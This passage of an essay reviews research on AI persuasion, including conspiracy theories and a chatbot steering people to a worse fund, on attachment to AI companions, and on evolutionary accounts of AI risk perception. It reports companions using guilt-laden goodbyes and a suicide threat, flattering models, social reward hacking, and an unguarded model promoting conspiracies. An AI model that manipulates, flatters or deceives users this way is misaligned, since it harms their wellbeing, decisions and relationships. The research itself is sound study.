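Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether AI persuasion depends on the truth. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed in them, responding to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs were nearly immune to argument. The result fits Mercier's view, because it suggests that believers had rarely met anyone who knew enough to answer them.

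In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each person an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. The sizes of the two effects were statistically indistinguishable, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. Participants rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it.

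Arguing for the truth still had some advantages. Sixteen percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when the AI argued for it. People who then heard a correction ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In a later experiment, people became much less willing to post in favour of a theory after hearing the case against it, but only slightly more willing after hearing the case for it. Sperber would expect this caution, since someone who repeats a falsehood in public risks being caught.

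The researchers also told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. Some of this drop came from conversations in which the AI ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, it could still mislead people by presenting true but suggestive details without context.

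People were similarly undiscriminating in the contest with the debaters. The share of a persuader's information that was wrong was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied. False claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned something as true claims were.

### Hijacked cue or ordinary reasoning

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The trials fall between the two, because people received reasons and seem to have thought about them, but could not check the facts during the conversation.

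People can be misled in this way even when their instincts are working properly. Someone who hears a dozen specific facts in favour of a policy, and none against it, has reason to think better of the policy, just as a juror who hears only one side's lawyer has reason to favour that side. If some of the facts turn out to be invented, the person was still reasoning normally, but from bad evidence.

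A mismatch argument based on the number of claims does survive, though, and it is better than the one about fluency. In E1, someone who could make many factual claims about a subject must have spent years learning about it, so the number of claims was a good sign of expertise. An AI can produce them instantly, whether or not they are true. Their number would then be an honest non-signal in Maynard's sense. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit this explanation. The data fit two others equally well. Each extra claim may persuade a little more by its content, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.

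An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the number of facts and the number of reasons independently. One AI would give three good reasons for a policy. Another would give the same three reasons padded with thirty true but irrelevant details, such as dates, names and the sizes of committees. A third would give many different reasons with few details. If quantity works as a cue, the padded version should persuade much better than the plain one. If people respond to content, the padding should add nothing and the third version should persuade best. The messages would have to be the same length, because long messages may also leave people too little time to think of objections.

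Even if the padded version proved more persuasive, that would not show that the response is inherited, because people could have learned at school that well-informed people know a lot of facts. The next step would be to give people repeated practice with an AI that makes many false claims, tell them each time which claims were false, and see whether they stop being impressed. If the response persisted after this training and also appeared in societies with very different schooling, an evolved cause would be much more plausible. Nobody has done this, so the trials to date show that AI can persuade people, but not that an evolved response is the reason.

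AI persuasion is important however the listener's mind evolved, because an AI that writes five times as much as a champion debater, almost instantly, has an advantage over the debater.

### Whether people can learn to resist

The evolutionary explanation would matter more if it correctly predicted that people cannot adjust. The evidence on whether they can is mixed, and much of it depends on what people are told.

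*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive about them in earlier trials. A plain label made little difference, but telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a small amount of teaching also helps. People seem to have the defence already but need a reason to use it, as Maynard's hypothesis implies.

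The evidence on purchases and investments is less encouraging. In the shopping experiment, a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced the share of people who chose the promoted product only from about 61 to 55.5 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that recommended the worse fund reduced the share who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as belonging to a bank with a disclosed interest in the choice.

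The fund experiment is the clearest case of AI leading people into a plain mistake, since no reasonable preference favours the worse fund. It also counts against part of Maynard's explanation. If people trust a chatbot because it seems to have nothing to gain, they should trust it less once they know that its owner does. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* gives him some support. It describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political view when they thought it came from an AI than from a person. Perhaps people see a partisan human as an opponent but do not see a bank's chatbot as a salesman. That would be a gap in what they have learned, and the fund experiment suggests that a line of small print won't correct it. Human advisers also steered people toward the worse fund, though less effectively, so people's susceptibility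 is not specific to AI.

Experience with AI seems to make people harder to persuade. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Better-educated people were slightly more resistant. In the contest with the debaters, the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. These results go against Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users are the most exposed, although a single conversation can't show what years of working with an AI might do. Frequent users may also have been more sceptical to begin with. Giving new users a persuasion test every few months over their first year would show whether resistance grows with practice, and whether it grows as fast as the models improve.

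## Attachment to AI companions

An AI can also influence people without arguing for anything. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer users a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and some users become deeply attached to it. According to the mismatch argument, these companions give the signs of care and availability that lead people to bond, but almost none of the practical help that made bonding worthwhile in E1. On this argument, users bond with a companion as they would with a friend, neglect people who could support them, and end up worse off.

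This version makes three testable predictions. First, attachment should form even in users who know the companion is a machine, and stronger signs of care should strengthen it. Second, using a companion should reduce contact with other people. Third, the wish to keep using it should grow without a matching gain in well-being. The claim would be doubtful if attachments usually ended once people understood what they were talking to, or if regular use made people happier and more sociable.

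### Attachment to a known machine

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that she exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room.

Some users today are just as clear about what they are talking to. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, quote a Replika user who called the companion "an AI, a program, a machine" but still worried about what would happen to her if the user could no longer log in. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked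 ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology in the survey, though less than a pet. But these Replika users had chosen the app and kept using it, so the survey can't show how most people would respond.

A large trial avoids this problem. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of several versions of the same language model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and others cold. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

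People who talked to a warm version reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Their interest in having an AI companion in future was also about 6 points higher. At the end, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were about half as high among people in a separate study who had talked to it only once, but the researchers did not assign people randomly between the two studies. Most participants still believed that AI is not conscious, and on average they saw theirs as more of a tool than a friend.

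The prediction about known machines therefore holds up well, at least for mild attachment. But attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest. If companions were a supernormal stimulus, like the giant egg that Baerends's gulls preferred, we would expect the warmest version to produce the strongest attachment. A companion's memory of earlier conversations, another plausible sign of care, made little difference to most outcomes.

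The appeal of warmth also faded. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, people grew sadder at parting, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers compare this to addiction, in which people want something more while enjoying it less.

About 23 percent of participants both wanted the AI more over time and liked it less. That is below the roughly 28 percent expected if the two trends were unrelated, given that 68 percent wanted it more and 41 percent liked it less. The randomized comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, roughly one more person showed the pattern.

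### Loneliness, company and well-being

AI companions can reduce loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports experiments in which talking to one helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up.

The longer trials are less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-semester university students. Each day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around 9 percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The AI did no better than the journal. The comparison may be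 unfair because the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand and a fellow student can also introduce you to other people, but these advantages are part of what the mismatch argument says a chatbot lacks.

In the British trial, a month with a warm AI rather than a cold one made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a plausible range of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

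These results fit the prediction that people will want more of an AI that does not make them better off. They don't support the prediction that it will replace human contact, since warmth did not lower social health. But ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends, and some users of companion apps spend hours a day on them.

The trial most often cited as evidence of displacement has the same limit. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, but did not assign how long each person used the chatbot. People who used it for longer were lonelier, more dependent on it and less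 social at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

However, participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is a correlation even though the trial was randomized. Someone having a bad month might both see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly across the whole sample, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

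The random assignments had small and somewhat puzzling effects. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. If confiding in someone builds a bond, they should have become more dependent. People who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed for the same amount of time. But using voice also made people talk longer, up to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people who spent the same time talking undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because someone who typed for six minutes was unusually keen, while someone who spoke for six minutes was average.

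For heavier use, researchers have to rely on surveys of people who chose a companion app. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Those who said they used the app mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than other users. Yet people who used the app more intensively for any purpose tended to score higher. Only 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason, although 51 percent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

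Participants answered the survey only once, so it gives little support to the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). People with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from the app, and they may have been unhappy before they installed it.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no direct link to well-being a year later, but the researchers found an indirect one. Early use predicted later use, and people with more later use spent less time with others and felt worse. The indirect link was 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th.

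Even that small figure may not reflect harm from the app. The second survey measured later use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so it can't show which came first. For example, a person who falls out with friends may feel worse and then turn to a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not return for the second survey. Among those who did, people who had used the app mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to still be using it, which does not fit well with the idea that attachment keeps people using it.

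Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, a better design for working out the order of events. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. The first result supports the claim that companions do harm, and the second supports the view that lonely people seek them out. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

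Some groups may benefit more than these averages suggest. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more among those who received one. A pilot study of another robot, with 15 older people, also reported less loneliness but had no control group. A study of a third robot found no statistically significant change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists studies of AI companions with mixed results, including more loneliness, less loneliness, and no measurable effect on dependence or social health.

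Displacement is thus the weakest of the three predictions so far. It probably happens to some users, but *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, concludes that nobody has yet measured its causal effect across a population.

### Goodbyes, flattery and social reward hacking

Companies have reasons to keep people talking, whatever the origin of the bond. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user in 1,200 conversations, exchanging a few messages and then saying goodbye. In 37 percent of them, the app replied with an emotional tactic. Some companions appealed to guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), some hinted at a secret, and some described physically holding the user back.

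In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is probably so large partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. The replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers in the long run.

Julian De Freitas, who led this research, explains the tactics in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* as exploiting the urge to look after others. A companion that seems hurt makes leaving feel like abandoning someone in need. If so, guilt and a sense of responsibility should keep people talking, and the tactics should work better on users who are more attached. In the experiments, curiosity and anger at being pressured seemed to keep people talking instead. Most participants had no long history with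 the chatbot, so the tactics can evidently work without a bond, but the caregiving explanation could still hold for devoted users.

People in longer relationships with AI companions have described the same behaviour. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI as young adults. Participants described companions that claimed to need their care and pushed them into sexual conversations they did not want. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

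*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), apparently based on the same interviews, reports many benefits as well. Participants said the relationship improved their mood, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. Some also said it felt like a drug they could not quit and left them less interested in human partners. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interview. Chen and Hiniker recruited largely through online communities for users of companions, so these accounts show that such effects can occur but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

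Flattery is a less obvious way to keep people coming back. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

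This is experimental evidence that an AI can weaken a human relationship, an effect the companion trials did not find. However, the harm came from bad advice about a quarrel and did not require attachment to the AI.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues call what these cases have in common "social reward hacking". In AI safety research, reward hacking means that a system scores well on the measure its developers chose but defeats their purpose. The standard example is a cleaning robot that earns points for clearing up mess and learns to knock over vases to make more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues to shape what a user wants or believes, in a way that raises its score and neglects the user's long-term well-being.

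A developer could create a harmful AI companion without intending any harm. The developer might train a model to earn high ratings or to prolong conversations. If flattery, affection and displays of need happen to raise the score, training strengthens them. The score doesn't include the user's well-being a year later, so nothing in training corrects the model if that well-being declines.

The British trial shows why this could easily happen. Developers often collect ratings after a single conversation, when warm versions had their greatest advantage. A model trained on such ratings would be warmer than people prefer after a month. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on ratings could explain the trend, but companies may also have made their models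 friendlier on purpose.

Social reward hacking requires only that people respond to praise and affection, and that developers reward a model for eliciting that response. Kirk and colleagues describe the human appetite for social reward as evolved, but the hacking would work equally well on people who had learned to value praise at school.

### Three explanations and their remedies

The evidence leaves open three explanations for why some people become attached to AI companions and do badly: an evolved bonding response, products that reward engagement, and loneliness they already had.

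Prior loneliness explains much of the variation in who uses AI companions and how heavily they use them. People with small social networks are more likely to seek companionship from Character.AI, and several of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to an AI because they lacked support from other people. But in a randomized trial, warm versions of an AI produced more attachment than cold ones, and loneliness cannot explain that difference because lonely people were equally likely to get either version. In a survey of 404 regular users cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most common reasons for using companions were enjoyment and curiosity, not loneliness.

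Product design explains the manipulative goodbyes and the difference between warm and cold versions of the same model. It does less to explain why people respond at all. Weizenbaum's secretary confided in a program that had no business model, and six of the 16 young adults had developed romantic feelings for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

Something in users must therefore make them respond to these cues, and an evolved bonding response is a good candidate. It would explain why knowing that a companion is an AI does not prevent attachment. But a habit learned over a lifetime of conversation with people could persist in the same way. Culture also seems to have some influence on how people see machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which belief in spirits made East Asian participants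 more likely to credit robots with thought, and Western participants more likely to credit them with emotion. This does not rule out an inherited tendency to bond, but it means researchers can't assume that everyone responds the same way.

A longer trial could compare the three explanations by randomly giving lonely and well-connected people a companion designed to keep them talking, one that lets them leave, or no companion. If new harm appeared only with the first companion, design would be the main cause. If both companions harmed people in both groups, a general bonding response would be more plausible. If lonely people did equally badly with or without a companion, their earlier loneliness would be the explanation. The causes may well combine, in which case the companion designed to keep people talking would harm lonely people most.

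Each explanation favours a different remedy. If the problem is a bonding response that persists even when users know they are talking to a machine, reminding them of this will achieve little. Developers would have to remove some of the cues that trigger it, such as claims to have feelings or a past. Users might not mind much, since participants in the British trial came to like the cold versions more over the month. However, making the warmest models only slightly less warm could increase attachment, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth.

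If the problem is design, regulators could ban companions from trying to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye, and developers could judge their models by how users are doing months later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* recommends keeping the features that comfort people, such as steady availability, and removing simulated distress. Knox and colleagues suggest giving relationships a natural end, and use the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s, as their example. Some Tamagotchis died when their owners neglected them, which upset children, but others grew up, found a partner and left home.

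If the problem is loneliness, the best remedy is other people. The student trial suggests that even a daily text exchange with a stranger can help, and Zhang and Zhao propose that companion apps direct users to human support when their messages suggest they need it. Simply taking companions away could be dangerous for some users. In one study of Replika users, 3 percent said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. No trial has tested these self-reports, but they are a good reason to have other help in place before restricting the apps.

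## Whether evolved minds misjudge the risk from AI

People might misjudge how dangerous AI is even if no AI ever persuades or charms them. There are two opposite evolutionary arguments for this. In one, humans worry too little about AI because they evolved to notice immediate, visible threats. In the other, they worry too much because they evolved to suspect hidden enemies.

### Too little fear or too much

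In QOSHE's *Our Evolutionary Blindness to the AI Revolution* (2026), a column from Psychology Today, Mike Brooks argues that evolved minds underestimate the risk from AI. He says human brains evolved to detect a snake in the grass or an angry face, while exponential change and abstract dangers are "invisible to us". His example is Moltbook, a website where 1.5 million AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) debated, formed communities and created a religion without most people knowing. But Brooks also reports that about 17,000 humans controlled those agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone who took Moltbook for a society of independent machines was overrating it, so the example fits the opposite view, that people overestimate the risk, about equally well.

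Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) makes the opposite case. Like Lim and colleagues, it argues that people evolved to be wary of outsiders. Even small signs of unfamiliar minds, such as tracks or an abandoned camp, could trigger this wariness, which should increase with the strangers' apparent abilities. Twenty sets of tracks are more frightening than one, and a sophisticated weapon more than a fishing pole. The article argues that a highly intelligent AI frightens people for the same reason. It adds that people also assume aliens and ghosts are hostile, without evidence about what either would want.

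A related argument concerns AI's desires rather than its strangeness. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that people fear a machine only if it wants something, however much it knows. The blog post *Lemoine Syndrome* calls such fears a projection of the human habit of reading minds.

Arguments that evolved minds misjudge the risk from AI rely on three supposed biases: underestimating exponential growth, caring too little about large numbers of lives, and seeing agents where there are none. The evidence is good for the first two and poor for the third, but evidence that a bias exists is not evidence that it evolved.

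### Underestimating exponential growth

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. This error is known as exponential growth bias. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 Swiss students during the first Covid lockdown. Some of them read that a country had 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26 percent a day, and estimated the number after 30 days without a calculator. The right answer is about a million. The median guess was 15,000, and 90 percent of the students guessed too low. If cases had instead risen by the first day's increase every day, the total would have been about 8,600, so the median guess was much closer to linear growth than to the right answer.

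The error depended heavily on the wording. Students who read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, gave a median guess of 256,000. Others estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases, and their median answer was exactly right. When the question gave the doubling time and also asked how long the growth would take, only 21 percent underestimated the growth.

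Logarithmic graphs can also help. Each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people reading such graphs predicted an epidemic growing by about 31 percent a day fairly accurately, though they still underestimated faster ones. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found a smaller bias among people who knew more mathematics. According to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people also extrapolate a falling series much more easily than a rising one.

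Evidence is mixed on whether training reduces this bias. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans underestimated the virus's recent growth by 46 percent. A three-sentence reminder about exponential growth reduced the error. In another experiment, people who estimated future cases in three-day steps reached final figures almost three times as high as those of people who guessed in one go. Both methods increased support for social distancing. But Schonger and Sele cite other attempts at teaching that had almost no effect, and the students in their own study who knew about the bias still made the error.

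None of these experiments tested whether the bias evolved. Perhaps nobody in E1 needed to project a number 30 days ahead, but people may also think in straight lines because they practised doing so at school. Schonger and Sele mention anthropological evidence that people naturally use logarithmic scales, which could just as well have led someone to predict that exponential growth would come easily to us.

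The bias also matters for AI only if AI is improving exponentially. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another exponential trend that humanity fails to understand. The paper describes capabilities as doubling every seven months, which would make AI about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, though it adds that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to similar data and found that the steepest part had already passed. They wanted to show that the exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make their own forecast. AI has kept improving quickly since then, but the start of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one, and only more data can show which it is. Someone who expects AI progress to slow down may have reached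 that view by studying the data rather than through bias.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests in which participants predicted lower test scores than AI systems went on to achieve, and experts' predictions were lower still. This supports the claim that people underestimate the speed of AI progress, but exponential growth bias is a doubtful explanation. Test scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so they can't grow exponentially for long, and AI experts presumably know more mathematics than most people. Experts have also overestimated progress, which a fixed tendency to underestimate it cannot explain. According to Quillette, experts in the 1950s expected machines to walk and understand speech very soon.

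### Insensitivity to the number of lives

Scope insensitivity means that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to prevent deaths from flooding. On average, participants spent £13,175 to save one person in Britain, but £7.04 per person to save 10,812.

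The spending limit explains much of that gap, because even the full £100,000 comes to only £9.25 each for so many people. The smaller projects are better evidence. Hardly any participants reached the limit when saving 32 people, yet they spent about £23,000 in total (£721 per person), less than twice what they spent on a single life.

The same people then read headlines in a brain scanner. Their brain responses increased with the money they stood to lose, but decreased as the number of British lives at risk rose. The sample was small, and a weak brain response does not prove that someone would refuse to help.

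People can become more sensitive to numbers when a question makes them compare. In one experiment from *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024), Americans said they would give an average of $47 toward Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Those who were first asked what they would give to one child gave an average answer of $90 for the 20. The donations were hypothetical, and $90 is still far less than 20 times what most people would give one child.

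It is unclear how scope insensitivity affects concern about human extinction. Eight billion deaths may feel little worse than a few thousand. But *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) found that compassion can start to fade with the second victim but recovers when the victims are described as a single unit, and "humanity" might work as such a unit. Scope insensitivity concerns how much people care about a disaster, not how likely they think it is, so a person could accurately estimate the probability of extinction and still do very little about it.

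These studies can't distinguish between two explanations for insensitivity to large numbers. It may have evolved in small bands, where someone could rarely help more than a few people, or it may simply be a by-product of the upper limit that any feeling must have.

### Seeing agents and enemies

The theory of overactive agency detection uses the same reasoning as Lim and colleagues' tiger example. Because a false alarm does little harm but missing a predator can be fatal, selection should have made people too ready to detect agents, especially when they feel threatened. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2017) describes experiments designed to test this in threatening situations.

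Willard and Russell-Wilks say that almost 30 years of research have produced no evidence for the theory, although it sounds sensible and researchers often cite it to explain belief in gods and spirits. They propose instead that people imagine supernatural agents when they reason, with some effort, about events they cannot otherwise explain. If the same is true of AI, people should be less inclined to credit it with desires once they understand how it works. *Lemoine Syndrome* criticises some celebrated AI pioneers for crediting AI with desires as readily as anyone else. That either counts against this idea or means that the pioneers have better reasons than the post acknowledges.

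People respond to chatbots as if they were people, at least in some ways, but they can see a mind in a machine without fearing it. Devoted Replika users worry about what will happen to their companion, not about what it might do to them. If seeing minds in machines distorts people's judgement, it could make them trust AI too much as easily as too little.

Even if AI has no desires, most of the possible danger also remains. *Lemoine Syndrome* says that AI only follows orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok", but such an algorithm can do great damage without wanting anything.

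### What people say they fear

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Few people would report such worry if AI dangers were invisible to evolved minds, so the strong version of the underrating claim is wrong, at least in the United States. A weaker version, that people are less worried than they should be, could still be true.

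The poll doesn't fit the overrating claim especially well either. Humans using AI to do harm worried 52 percent of respondents more, while autonomous AI agents worried 33 percent more. If an instinctive fear of alien minds were the main cause of concern, one would expect more people to choose the agents than human misuse.

Concern also changes too quickly for an evolved trait to explain the change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of American liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61 percent are now. Among conservatives, the figure barely moved, from 45 to 44 percent. Human nature did not change in those three years, and certainly not among liberals alone. News and politics are much more likely causes. (The Quinnipiac poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.)

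Telling a pollster that you are worried takes almost no effort. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but people can hold such opinions without ever writing to a politician or changing their vote.

Brooks might say that people who worry about AI and do nothing know about the danger but cannot feel it. A simpler explanation is that one person can do very little to stop an AI company, so even someone who judged the risk perfectly might do nothing. Researchers could compare the two explanations by varying how much difference people's help would make. If people act when their help is likely to matter, their earlier inaction was not due to an inability to feel the danger.

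Polls also cannot show whether the public worries too much or too little. In the Covid experiments, researchers could compare each guess with the correct number. Nobody has a correct number for the risk of extinction from AI, so anyone who calls the public's concern an underestimate or an overestimate is assuming an answer.

### Explaining a belief without refuting it

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. A person who thinks the real risk is 50 percent can blame the low figure on a brain built to notice snakes. A person who thinks the risk is negligible can blame the same figure on an ancient fear of strangers. Both explanations are available whatever the true risk is, and neither includes any evidence about AI. (The prediction that people will both distrust AI and trust it too much has a similar flaw.)

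In *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), the psychologist Iris Berent thinks that machines that act for themselves disturb us because they violate an instinctive expectation, as the golem of Jewish legend did. People expect living agents to move by themselves but objects to move only when something pushes them, so a ball that starts rolling on its own is astonishing. Berent concedes that this does not make a robot rebellion impossible. An evolved fear can be a fear of something dangerous. For example, people may well have evolved to fear snakes, some of which are venomous.

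Explaining why someone holds a belief matters when a feeling is their only reason for it. If people would feel uneasy about AI whether or not it was dangerous, their unease is not evidence of danger, though discounting it gives no reason to think AI is safe. Similarly, if fear responds mainly to things like snakes and angry faces, feeling calm about AI is only weak evidence that it is safe.

Most people who argue about AI risk in public also give other reasons, which need separate answers. The Quillette article claims that AI will have whatever temperament people choose to give it, as dogs do, and that human-like AI is unlikely for decades. The first claim is doubtful, since developers who trained chatbots to earn high ratings unintentionally made them flatter users. The second looked more plausible in 2017, when the article said that AI modelled on the nervous system "can do almost nothing",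 but today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the nervous system. The article's evolutionary explanation of why Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were afraid does not depend on whether either claim is right.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari instead uses evolution as evidence about the machines. Quanta Magazine quotes him telling an audience at Davos in January 2026 that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie, and that AI agents have now shown they can acquire the will to survive. The magazine suggests that his view of evolution may be skewed, and expresses doubt that a machine can want anything. Researchers can test whether a particular AI system deceives its users or resists being switched off without settling either question.

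## How far the argument should move an estimate of risk

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI influence will do serious harm, and then reads the argument that human minds cannot cope with AI because they evolved without it. How far they should raise their estimate depends on how much more often people can make this argument about dangerous technologies than about harmless ones.

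### The odds calculation

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* puts it, says to multiply the odds before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

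The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. An argument that fits a harmless technology as well as a harmful one doesn't undermine either hypothesis.

The numbers in the next two examples are invented. Suppose people could tell a mismatch story about 95 percent of the technologies that prove seriously harmful and 80 percent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.19. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1.19 to 9, so an estimate of 10 percent rises to about 12 percent.

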